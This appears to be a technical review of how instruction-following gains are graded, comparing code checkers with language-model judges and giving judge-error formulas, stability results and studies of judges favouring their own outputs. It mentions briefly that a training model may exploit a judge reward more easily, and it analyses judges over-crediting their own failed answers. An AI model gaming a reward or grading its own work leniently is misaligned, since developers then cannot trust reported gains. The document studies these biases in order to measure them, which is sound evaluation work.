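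The judge's prompt can push its errors in one direction. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a judge told to be strict and conservative graded 200 outputs for compliance with format and structure. A person reviewed 20 of them and found that all 20 complied, so every disagreement between the judge and the reviewer was a false rejection. But a strict prompt doesn't guarantee strict grading. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) also told their judges to be strict in *MCJudgeBench*, and most of those judges marked partly satisfied constraints as fully satisfied more often than as partly satisfied.

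### Dividing the constraints between code and a judge

An evaluator can send each constraint to the grader that suits it. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) calls constraints hard if simple rules can check them and soft if they need a judgement about meaning. The paper first compares graders on pairs of answers, where the grader has to pick the one that follows the instruction better. This set of pairs is also called IFBench, but it is unrelated to Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark.

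The judges were Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which reasons before it answers, and the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which doesn't. In the "hard" column the weaker answer breaks only hard constraints, and in the "soft" column it breaks only soft ones.

| Grader | Hard (%) | Soft (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B only | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
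| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

The combination did best, but none of these figures is impressive, since random guessing would pick the better answer half the time. Many of the misses are probably ties. For example, if the weaker answer fails only on style, code that checks length gives both answers the same result, and a tie apparently counts as an error. The overall scores also depend on the mix of constraints. Code beats QwQ-32B by 11 points here but would lose on a set of mostly soft constraints. Wen and colleagues also caution that GPT-4o created the pairs and no person verified them.

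Peng and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3 SFT, using each arrangement as the reward. Their dataset has 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, about 78% of them soft. In the main version, code checks whether the answer meets all the hard constraints, the judge checks whether it meets all the soft ones, and the reward is the average of the two verdicts. Multi-IF tests several turns in several languages, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraints.

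| Reward | IFEval (%) | Multi-IF, third turn (%) | CFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for both | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft, hard ungraded | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard, soft ungraded | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

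When QwQ-32B graded everything, the trained model came within three points of the best IFEval score, even though QwQ-32B had picked the right answer in under a third of the hard pairs. Ties may also explain this, because in GRPO a tie gives no signal, whereas a wrong ranking pushes the model in the wrong direction. A grader can therefore be useful for training but too inaccurate to measure the result.

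The code-only reward lowered the CFBench score by four points, but this run also left more than three-quarters of the constraints ungraded, so it isn't a clean comparison of code with a judge. Peng and colleagues also saw the reward rise faster with a judge alone, and suspect that a judge is easier to exploit.

Judges also require a lot of computing power. QwQ-32B ran on eight GPUs and took about 180 seconds to grade each batch, roughly 80% of the time for a training step. Peng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter judge on QwQ-32B's verdicts, which took 120 seconds on one GPU. Training with this smaller judge produced a model that scored 80.0% on IFEval.

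### Judging one constraint at a time

An adherence score depends on deciding whether one answer meets one constraint, which is a different skill from choosing between two answers. MCJudgeBench, by Lee and colleagues, measures this skill using 141 instructions with 653 constraints. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the answers, and people labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no". For example, one instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter e. The answer gets "yes" for having two sentences, "yes" for grammar and "no" for avoiding the letter, because it includes the words "a lone tree". Three annotators labelled a tenth of the instructions independently and agreed closely.

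Accuracy is misleading here because 555 of the 653 labels are "yes". A judge that always answered "yes" would score 85.0%, and only three of the 11 judge configurations beat that. Macro-F1 is more informative because it gives the rare labels as much weight as "yes". It is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, and each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it uses that label with the share of the label's true cases it finds.

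Lee and colleagues measured stability in two main ways. To test resampling, they ran the same judge prompt five times with random sampling. To test changes to the prompt, they turned sampling off and compared the original with three variants, which reordered the constraints, reformatted them or rearranged the prompt's sections. None of the variants paraphrases anything, so they probably understate sensitivity to wording. The last row of the table is a calculation.

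| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 | Any change in five runs (%) | Change between two runs (%) | Change with a prompt variant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.5 | 0.592 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 80.9 | 0.616 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1 | 0.607 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 82.8 | 0.637 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2 | 0.585 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
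| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 84.8 | 0.603 | 14.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 85.8 | 0.598 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3 | 0.529 | 24.2 | 12.8 | 6.3 |
| Always "yes" | 85.0 | 0.306 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two-run column is the fairer comparison with the prompt column, which compares two verdicts at a time. The five-run column shows the most instability for several judges, but it counts a constraint as unstable if any of five verdicts differs. On the two-run measure, rearranging the prompt changed more verdicts than resampling did for every proprietary judge without reasoning. With reasoning, the results were mixed. Averaging several runs of one judge prompt therefore won't remove all the instability.

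For most judges, changing the judge prompt corrected wrong verdicts about as often as it made right ones wrong. GPT-5.2 without reasoning was an exception, with 64% of these changes for the worse and a net loss of about two points of accuracy. Even balanced changes could move an adherence score if they turned more failures into passes than passes into failures. An evaluator can check for this by grading both models' answers with two or three arrangements of the judge prompt and seeing how much the gain changes.

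Small changes to an answer can also affect a judge's verdict. Lee and colleagues lightly paraphrased or rearranged answers and kept 201 versions for which people confirmed that every label still held. Between 3.6% and 7.5% of the verdicts changed anyway. Since training usually changes a model's style, it could also change a judge's verdicts without changing how well the model follows instructions.

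Some judges also return verdicts in a form that software can't read. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of verdicts that change with a prompt variant rises from 10.5% to 27.6% if unreadable verdicts count as changes. Evaluators need a rule for unreadable verdicts before they grade, because silently dropping them can change which answers count towards the score.

### Ranking several answers

Reward-based training needs a grader that can correctly rank several answers to the same prompt. Wen and colleagues built IF-RewardBench to test this ability. It contains 842 instructions and 6,011 answers from 16 models. All the answers to a given instruction come from one model, which limits differences in style. People or existing checkers decided whether each answer met each constraint. One answer ranks above another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. Two annotators had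 to confirm each ranking.

The 14 general models that used a checklist gave a yes-or-no verdict on each constraint, and an answer's score was the share of constraints met. In a separate overall test, judges compared answers in pairs without the checklist. Kendall correlation measures how closely a judge's ranking agrees with the human one, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. Without ties, a correlation of 0.609 would mean the judge ordered about 80% of pairs the same way as humans, and 0.755 about 88%.

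| Judge | F1, met constraints | F1, unmet constraints | Ranking, with checklist | Ranking, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.865 | 0.455 | 0.356 | 0.178 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 | 0.048 |

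All the judges were much better at recognising met constraints than unmet ones, and they differed far more in the second column than in the first. This is partly because 74.6% of the constraints were met, but people judged the same mix and did better. Judges did relatively well on numbers and format, worse on style and role-playing, and worse still when instructions had conditions or several steps. Reward models, which developers train to score answers, did poorly, and none had an overall correlation above 0.2.

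Judges can also systematically favor the wrong answer. Some instructions contain a system message that conflicts with the user's prompt, and the benchmark gives the system message priority. On these, DeepSeek-V3.2's correlation was −0.474, because it tended to favor answers that obeyed the user. Only Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini had positive correlations. Judges need to be given the order of priority, which an explicit checklist can specify.

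Wen and colleagues found that judges ranked the answers of stronger models less accurately, perhaps because those answers were better and more alike. So a judge's error rate may well change as a model improves. But each ranking in the benchmark contains answers from only one model, so the results don't show whether a judge would favour a trained model over the same model before training.

### Checklists and reasoning

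Every judge in the table that was evaluated on both tests ranked answers better with a checklist, but the tests also differ in format, since one scores answers singly and the other compares them in pairs. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, the judge similarly agreed with the code more often when it received explicit checks and the evidence for each one (85 of 88 calls) than when it received a general description of what should happen (76 of 88). Both the questions and the evidence changed, so the explicit checks may not account for the whole increase. The code also made errors, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

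None of these studies compares a separate call for each constraint with a single call that returns a verdict on every constraint. Wen and colleagues used a single call, citing earlier work that found it cheaper and better for reasoning models. With more than five constraints per instruction on average, separate calls would require more than five times as many requests. A reasonable default is to ask for a separate verdict on each constraint in one call, then rerun a sample with separate calls to see whether the verdicts change.

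Asking the judge for one verdict on a whole list of constraints seems riskier than asking about each one separately. Peng and colleagues asked the judge whether an answer met all its soft constraints at once, and they think this may explain why Qwen2.5-72B did so much worse than QwQ-32B as a training grader. A single verdict also doesn't show which constraint failed, so a person can't easily check it.

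Language-model judges are generally more accurate when they reason before giving a verdict. In IF-RewardBench, turning reasoning off lowered GLM-4.6's correlation from 0.422 to 0.284 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.285 to 0.253. In MCJudgeBench, reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four judges that Lee and colleagues tested with and without it. But it also made three of them less stable under resampling. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of constraints on which the verdict changed at least once in five runs rose from 2.9% to 14.1%.

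Taking the majority verdict of several runs helps with this kind of instability. Five runs raised GLM-4.6's correlation with a checklist from 0.422 to 0.484, and more runs didn't raise it further. Qwen3-32B's correlation rose by only about 0.01. Voting can't fix an error that the judge makes every time, such as treating partial compliance as full compliance.

### How grader errors change a gain

Let *p* be true adherence, the share of constraints that the answers really meet. Let *a* be the false credit rate and *b* the false rejection rate. Out of all constraints, a share *p*(1 − *b*) are met and pass, and a share (1 − *p*)*a* are unmet but pass anyway. The measured score *m* is the sum:

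*m = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)*

If *a* and *b* are the same for both models, the first *a* on the right cancels when one subtracts the starting score from the trained score:

*measured gain = (1 − a − b) × true gain*

Constant error rates therefore shrink the measured gain, as long as the false credit and false rejection rates add up to less than one. Suppose training raises true adherence from 60% to 70%, and the grader has a false credit rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 5%. The measured score is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 65% before training and 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 72.5% after. The measured gain is 7.5 points, three-quarters of the true ten.

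The grader might also give the trained model more false credit, perhaps because that model's failures look more like successes. If the false-credit rate doubles to 40%, the same real improvement produces a gain of 13.5 points. Even if adherence doesn't improve, the score rises by eight points.

| Case | True adherence, before and after (%) | False credit rate, before and after (%) | Measured score, before and after (%) | Measured gain |
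|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant errors | 60 → 70 | 20 → 20 | 65.0 → 72.5 | 7.5 |
| False credit rises | 60 → 70 | 20 → 40 | 65.0 → 78.5 | 13.5 |
| False credit rises, no improvement | 60 → 60 | 20 → 40 | 65.0 → 73.0 | 8.0 |

The general formula separates these effects. With subscript 0 for the starting model and 1 for the trained model:

*measured gain = (1 − a₀ − b₀)(p₁ − p₀) + (1 − p₁)(a₁ − a₀) − p₁(b₁ − b₀)*

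The first term is the shrunken true gain. The second is extra false credit, which can occur only on constraints the trained model doesn't meet. The third is the change in false rejections, which can occur only on constraints it meets. In the second row of the table, the terms are 7.5, 6 and 0 points.

Which grading error matters more depends on how often the model follows instructions. At 95% adherence, a 20-point rise in the false-credit rate adds one point to the score, while a five-point fall in the false-rejection rate adds 4.75. At 50% adherence, the same changes add ten points and 2.5. So false rejections are the main threat when scoring strong models on an easy benchmark such as IFEval, while false credit can matter more on a harder one. Code checkers also make false rejections, as when IFEval's strict check fails postscripts in bold.

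If the error rates are known, one can recover true adherence by rearranging the first formula:

*p = (m − a) / (1 − a − b)*

The correction needs separate rates for each model. In the second row of the table, an evaluator who pooled the labels from equal samples of both models' answers would find a false credit rate of about 29%. Using that rate for both models would change the measured gain from 13.5 points to about 20, which is further from the true gain of 10 points.

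### Choosing a grader and checking it

Code is the better choice if someone can write a check whose verdicts a careful reader would accept for any reasonable answer. Otherwise, it's better to use a language-model judge that reasons first and then gives a verdict on each constraint. If a benchmark uses both graders, it's better to report their scores separately as well as together, because their errors need different checks.

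A report should name the judge behind each score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*, for example, gives GPT-5's score on MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversation, as 69.6% "as graded by o3‑mini". Scores from different judges, or from the same judge with different prompts, aren't directly comparable. If the grader changes between two models' evaluations, the only safe remedy is to regrade both sets of answers with the same grader.

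Testing a checker starts with a few answers on either side of each limit, such as 399 and 400 words, and some in odd formats. For judges, and for checkers that have to interpret free text, people should then label a sample of real outputs from both the starting and trained models, without knowing which model wrote an answer or what verdict the grader gave. Two people should label each output and settle their disagreements, since even the trained annotators in IF-RewardBench initially disagreed on about 8% of verdicts.

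It is efficient to sample the grader's passes and failures separately, so that rare failures aren't missed. For each model, let *c* be the share of sampled passes that people confirm and *d* the share of sampled failures that they overturn. Then:

*estimated adherence = m × c + (1 − m) × d*

In the example with rising false credit, people would confirm about 84.7% of the trained model's passes and overturn about 16.3% of its failures. Its estimated pass rate is then 0.785 × 0.847 + 0.215 × 0.163, or 70%. The same calculation gives 60% for the starting model, so the estimated gain is ten points, which matches the true gain.

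With labels for 100 passes and 100 failures from each model, sampling error in the labels alone leaves the estimated gain uncertain by about seven points either way, if the labels are independent. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many labels. A sample of this size can reveal a grader whose errors account for most of a large gain, but it can't confirm a gain of three points.

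## Testing whether a judge favours its own outputs

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to over-credit its own outputs more than those of unrelated models. A judge without this bias may still score its own answers highly, either because they are better or because it is lenient with every model.

### A ratio of false credit rates

To rule out deserved credit, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, look only at criteria that the answers failed. To rule out general leniency, they compare the judge's false credit rate on its own outputs with its average rate on other models' outputs:

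*self-preference ratio = false credit rate on own outputs / mean false credit rate on unrelated models' outputs*

The ratio is the share of its own failures that a judge credits as passes, divided by the share it credits for unrelated models. A judge that credits 26% of its own failures and 20% of theirs has a ratio of 1.3, and so does a judge twice as lenient, at 52% and 40%. A second ratio covers models from the judge's own family, which don't count as unrelated.

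The calculation requires knowing which criteria an answer actually failed. Code can determine this for the constraints it can check, and its result doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer. If a second judge decided instead, its own biases and mistakes would affect the ratio.

Pombal and colleagues had 12 models write answers and grade one another's: three Gemma 3 models, two Llama 4 models, three Qwen 3 models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Haiku. They used IFEval, LiveCodeBench (programming problems where each criterion is a test the program must pass) and HealthBench (medical conversations with human-written criteria). In the main experiments, the judge saw one criterion at a time and answered yes or no. Code supplies the correct verdicts for IFEval and LiveCodeBench, but not for HealthBench.

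### Small samples on IFEval

The judges agreed with IFEval's code on 81% to 91% of verdicts. A judge that marked every constraint as met would have agreed on 89.7%, because the answers failed only 1,030 of 10,008 constraints. Only the two OpenAI models agreed more often than that.

Eleven of the 12 judges had a self-preference ratio above one, but Pombal and colleagues claim statistical significance for only two. The table shows the largest judge from each family. The last column shows the calculated number of points that the judge's extra credit adds to its own instruction-level score.

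| Judge | Own failures credited | Others' failures credited (%) | Ratio | 95% interval | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 94 of 99 (94.9%) | 87.6 | 1.08 | 1.02 to 1.14 | 0.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53 of 67 (79.1%) | 70.6 | 1.12 | 0.98 to 1.27 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 52 of 65 (80.0%) | 61.7 | 1.30 | 1.11 to 1.48 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 of 32 (21.9%) | 14.9 | 1.47 | 0.48 to 2.53 | 0.3 |
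| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 23 of 64 (35.9%) | 36.6 | 0.98 | 0.64 to 1.32 | −0.1 |

GPT-5 has the highest ratio, but the evidence for it is the weakest. GPT-5 failed only 32 constraints as a generator, and two fewer false credits would have lowered its ratio to about 1.05. The interval is compatible with GPT-5 crediting its own failures anywhere from half as often to two and a half times as often as other models' failures.

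Mismatches between some IFEval prompts and their checkers may also have raised GPT-5's ratio, since a judge that overrules the checker on such a prompt may be right. A handful of these cases would matter among GPT-5's 32 failures, while weak models have enough real failures to dilute them.

The ratio also has an upper limit. Gemma 3 4B credited 95.8% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.04 even if it had credited all of its own failures. A ratio close to one may therefore mean only that the judge passes nearly everything.

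The ratio also leaves out false rejections, which matter more than false credit on an easy benchmark such as IFEval. A judge could also favour itself by rejecting fewer of its own correct answers. False credits account for only a small part of Claude Sonnet's errors, so it rejected more than a tenth of the constraints that were met. The ratio doesn't show whether it rejected its own answers less often.

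According to the paper's abstract, judges can be more than 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion when the output is their own. (An earlier version had "up to 50%" and referred to IFEval.) No self-preference ratio in the main IFEval results reaches 1.5, so the claim depends on LiveCodeBench, where six of the 12 judges exceed that ratio. On IFEval, ratios above 1.5 appear only in secondary analyses. GPT-5's ratio is 1.66 (1.10 to 2.35) when models are compared by the share of constraints each answer meets. When the amount of judge reasoning is varied, Claude Sonnet's ratio is between 1.55 and 1.63 at the three levels tested, with every interval above one, compared with 0.98 at its default setting. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge's self-preference ratio in one configuration carries over to another.

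### How a ratio can reach 20

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs had failed (38.0%), but only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of 20.15 (interval 16.57 to 24.58). The ratio is so large because the second rate is so small. If both rates were ten points higher, the ratio would be about four, though the gap between them would be the same. GPT-5's programs failed fewer than 6% of all tests, so the extra credit adds about 2.1 points to its score. That could still change a ranking, but it is a much smaller effect than "20 times as likely" suggests.

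The comparison may also be unfair to strong models, because their mistakes are harder to spot. For example, a program that fails on one rare input looks more convincing than one that doesn't run. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping programs by how accurately all 12 judges graded them. GPT-5's ratio fell to about 14 in the two hardest of the four groups they report and 7.4 in the next. In the easiest group, GPT-5 credited none of its own failures. They also compared GPT-5 with one model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet, 7.1 against gpt-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B.

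Difficulty therefore seems to explain only part of the ratio. Even the last comparison doesn't fully separate authorship from difficulty, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one subtle and one obvious.

### Medical answers graded against a panel

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, many of them subjective. There was no code to decide which criteria an answer meets, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges, one from each model family. They measured how far each judge's score for a model differed from the panel's score, then subtracted that judge's average difference across all 12 models to remove general leniency.

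On this measure, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100 (4.1 to 5.2) and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Five of the 12 judges were less lenient than usual with their own outputs, although the paper describes a clear pattern of judges favouring themselves. Llama 4 Scout gave itself 2.6 extra points even though its self-preference ratio was only 0.80. The two measures can give different results because the score also depends on false rejections and the criteria's weights.

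The panel makes these numbers less certain than those from IFEval, because GPT-5 may be right where it disagrees with the panel. The panel can also hide bias, because every family has a vote in it. When Pombal and colleagues removed the judge's own family from the panel, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26. So gpt-oss-120B had looked unbiased partly because its own votes helped define the right answer.

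### Deserved preference and poor judging

In most earlier work, judges chose between two answers, one of them their own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, argued that much of the judges' preference for their own answers is justified. They tested 11 judges on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could determine which answer was correct. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and were usually right to do so. On mathematics problems where exactly one answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own.

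But when Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because the model rarely made mistakes. Its preference for its own answers is therefore mostly justified overall, even though it is mostly wrong when a judge is needed to catch an error.

Open-ended tasks have no correct answer to compare with. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, proposed the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

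*DBG score = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold judges give those answers*

The gold judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which were among the models whose bias the main experiments measured. In one comparison with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while the gold judges gave them 54.5%. Qwen had therefore slightly underrated itself, and its DBG score was negative. Comparing Qwen's figure only with the 50.0% that the Llama model gave Qwen's answers would have suggested mild self-preference.

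The gold judgements are approximate. On 100 pairs of answers, human annotators gave one model a win rate of 63% and the gold judges gave it 66%, but the two groups agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs, when chance alone would produce about 54% agreement. A DBG score of one or two points is therefore hard to distinguish from error in the gold judgements.

Poor judging can also raise a DBG score, even when the judge has no preference for its own text. Suppose a judge picks winners by coin toss, and its own answers deserve to win 10% of the time. It will give them a win rate of 50%, for a DBG score of 40 points. The smallest judge tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 41.7 points when paired with the far stronger Llama-3.1-70B, and the larger Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. The small model may have been unable to tell good answers from bad ones.

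Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative, replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to that alternative, and asked the judge to choose again. A judge that picks the other model's worse answer just as often is making mistakes, but it isn't favouring itself. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own worse answers a 49.8% probability of winning and gave other models' worse answers almost the same probability.

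Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On MMLU, a set of factual multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B was still 19 points more likely to choose its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. Several large models kept a substantial preference of this kind, while many small ones had none.

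Pombal and colleagues' ratio already compares a judge's errors on its own answers with its errors on other models' answers, so general incompetence affects both sets of errors. The 10.4% figure therefore doesn't mean that their ratios should shrink by nine-tenths. Roytburg and colleagues match the answers more closely, by using the same question and the same outcome, but even then one wrong answer can be more persuasive than another.

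### When the bias cancels from a reported gain

The effect on a score depends on how many constraints the answers fail. Let *p* be true adherence, *a* the judge's false credit rate on unrelated models and *R* the self-preference ratio. The extra score is:

*extra score = (1 − p) × a × (R − 1)*

If a judge credits 20% of other models' failures, a ratio of 1.3 means it credits 26% of its own. When the judged model fails 30% of its constraints, that difference adds 0.30 × 0.06, or 1.8 percentage points, to its measured adherence. When it fails 5%, the same ratio adds 0.3 points.

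The extra score affects a reported gain only if it changes between the starting model and the trained one. The table uses a false credit rate of 20% on unrelated models and assumes no false rejections.

| True adherence, before and after (%) | Ratio, before and after | Extra points, before and after | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 → 70 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0 → 0 | 8.0 |
| 60 → 70 | 1.3 → 1.3 | 2.4 → 1.8 | 7.4 |
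| 60 → 70 | 1.0 → 1.3 | 0 → 1.8 | 9.8 |
| 60 → 60 | 1.0 → 1.3 | 0 → 2.4 | 2.4 |

If the judge favours the starting model and the trained model equally, its bias slightly reduces a real gain, because the trained model has fewer failures for it to over-credit. If training doesn't change adherence, the bias cancels out. A judge from the same family as both models therefore doesn't necessarily exaggerate a gain, though it would distort a comparison with another company's model.

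The bias inflates a gain when training makes the outputs more like the judge's own. This could happen if the judge wrote some of the training data. Li and colleagues (2025), cited by Pombal and colleagues, found that judges can favour models trained on data those judges generated. A judge could therefore favour a trained model from a different company. The starting model wasn't trained on the judge's data, so subtracting its score won't remove the bias.

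An experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues also suggests that training data matters. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations. When each model judged its own answers against the other's, the DBG score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen. The models' official instruction-tuned versions, which were trained differently, scored 6.1 and 7.6. Shared data may have made the two models' answers more alike and so reduced each model's preference for its own. But fine-tuning could also have made them better judges, and the DBG score can't separate these effects.

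Neither result shows how large the bias would be after reward-based training on constraints. Measuring that requires one fixed judge and outputs from the same model before and after the training. If one model family provides both the reward and the evaluation, the reward can also push the model towards whatever that family scores too highly.

### Recognition, familiarity and style

One proposed cause of self-preference is that judges recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that the strength of self-preference rose linearly with a model's ability to identify its own text. To test whether recognition causes the preference, they fine-tuned models to recognise their own outputs almost perfectly and, as controls, fine-tuned them on other properties.

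When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiments with their control, however, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own worse summaries than other models' worse summaries. GPT-5 supplied the correct choices in this version, and it may have its own biases. Still, the result leaves it unclear whether the models favoured their own summaries in the original experiments, let alone why.

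Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. On IFEval, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, with overlapping intervals. These figures fit the recognition hypothesis, but a model may instead label a program as its own because it judges the program correct, and pass it for the same reason.

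Familiarity may also explain self-preference. A judge may favour any text it finds predictable, and its own text is usually the most predictable. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing judges' own outputs with other outputs within the most predictable quarter. The ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation there. On IFEval it was 0.94, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.03, so familiarity could account for the little self-preference these judges show on code-checkable constraints.

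Style also seems to matter. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, and Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This remedy isn't practical when measuring adherence, because rewriting an answer can change its word count, commas and anything else a constraint might cover.

On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio across all 12 judges rose from 0.90 for their shortest outputs to 5.32 for their longest. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval there was no clear trend. Reward-based training often makes answers longer, so a judge might over-credit the trained model more for that reason alone, at least on some tasks.

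### Reducing the bias

A panel of judges from several families helps most when the individual judges are strongly biased. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of the five judges in the IFEval table above and measured how often the panel credited each member's failed outputs. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18, and three other members' ratios also fell significantly. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10 and Qwen 3 235B's from 1.30 to 1.19, but none of the changes was significant on its own.

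Voting can't remove errors that the judges share. Even on the few IFEval constraints that every model failed, the five judges' verdicts agreed more often than chance, so they tended to pass the same wrong answers. It makes sense to exclude any judge related to the models under test, since its vote is most likely to be biased. Replacing it with another model from the same family isn't enough, since GPT-5's ratio for the related gpt-oss-120B was 11.9 on LiveCodeBench.

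Removing criteria on which the judges often disagree also lowered self-preference on IFEval. But it changes the test, probably by making it easier, and an evaluator could choose a cut-off for disagreement that happens to favour the trained model. Evaluators should fix the cut-off in advance, remove the same criteria for both models, and also report the score on the full set of criteria.

It is better to have a judge grade one answer at a time than choose between its own answer and another model's, because Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons. Bias was similar whether judges gave an overall score or a verdict on each criterion. Judges were slightly less biased when they saw all the criteria at once than when they saw them one by one, which slightly favours grading a whole checklist in a single call.

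The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned first, and that longer reasoning helped more. Roytburg and colleagues, who controlled for poor judging, found no consistent benefit, and Qwen models seemed to become more biased. Claude Sonnet's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92% at the tested reasoning levels, while its self-preference ratio rose from about 1 to about 1.6. These findings can all be true, because reasoning may prevent many false credits but fewer of them on the judge's own outputs. In that case, the ratio rises even as the distortion in points shrinks. Having the judge reason is still worthwhile, but not as a correction for self-preference.

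An evaluator can test a judge on the actual models by giving it constraints that code can check and comparing its false credit rates on the starting model, the trained model and several unrelated models. Detecting a rise from 20% to 26% would take roughly 770 independent failures from each model being compared, for an 80% chance of a significant result. IFEval has only 834 constraints, and a strong model fails a few dozen of them. A harder set of constraints, or several answers to each prompt, would supply more failures, although repeated failures on one prompt aren't independent. The result also applies directly only to constraints that code can check, so a judge that treats both models alike on word counts may still favour one on tone.

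## Judging a gain trained against code checkers

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and applied it to mathematics and to constraints like IFEval's. Pyatkin and colleagues took a model from the same family, Tülu 3 8B DPO, and trained it further with IF-RLVR. (DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.)

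The table lists their scores. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge compares the model's answers to open-ended requests with a fixed baseline model's answers. GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO (starting model) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Finished Tülu 3 8B | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
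| Starting model after IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

IF-RLVR improved the starting model's score by 11.1 points on IFEval and 19.1 on IFBench. The paper's introduction reports gains of 9.8 points on IFEval (82.4 to 92.2) and 17.0 on IFBench (28.9 to 45.9). Its baseline is the finished Tülu 3, which had a further round of reinforcement learning after DPO, rather than the model IF-RLVR started from. The final IFBench score of 45.9 may also be a mistake, since the results table gives 44.6 and another table gives 45.9 for a trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Using 44.6, the IFBench gain over the finished Tülu 3 is 15.7 points.

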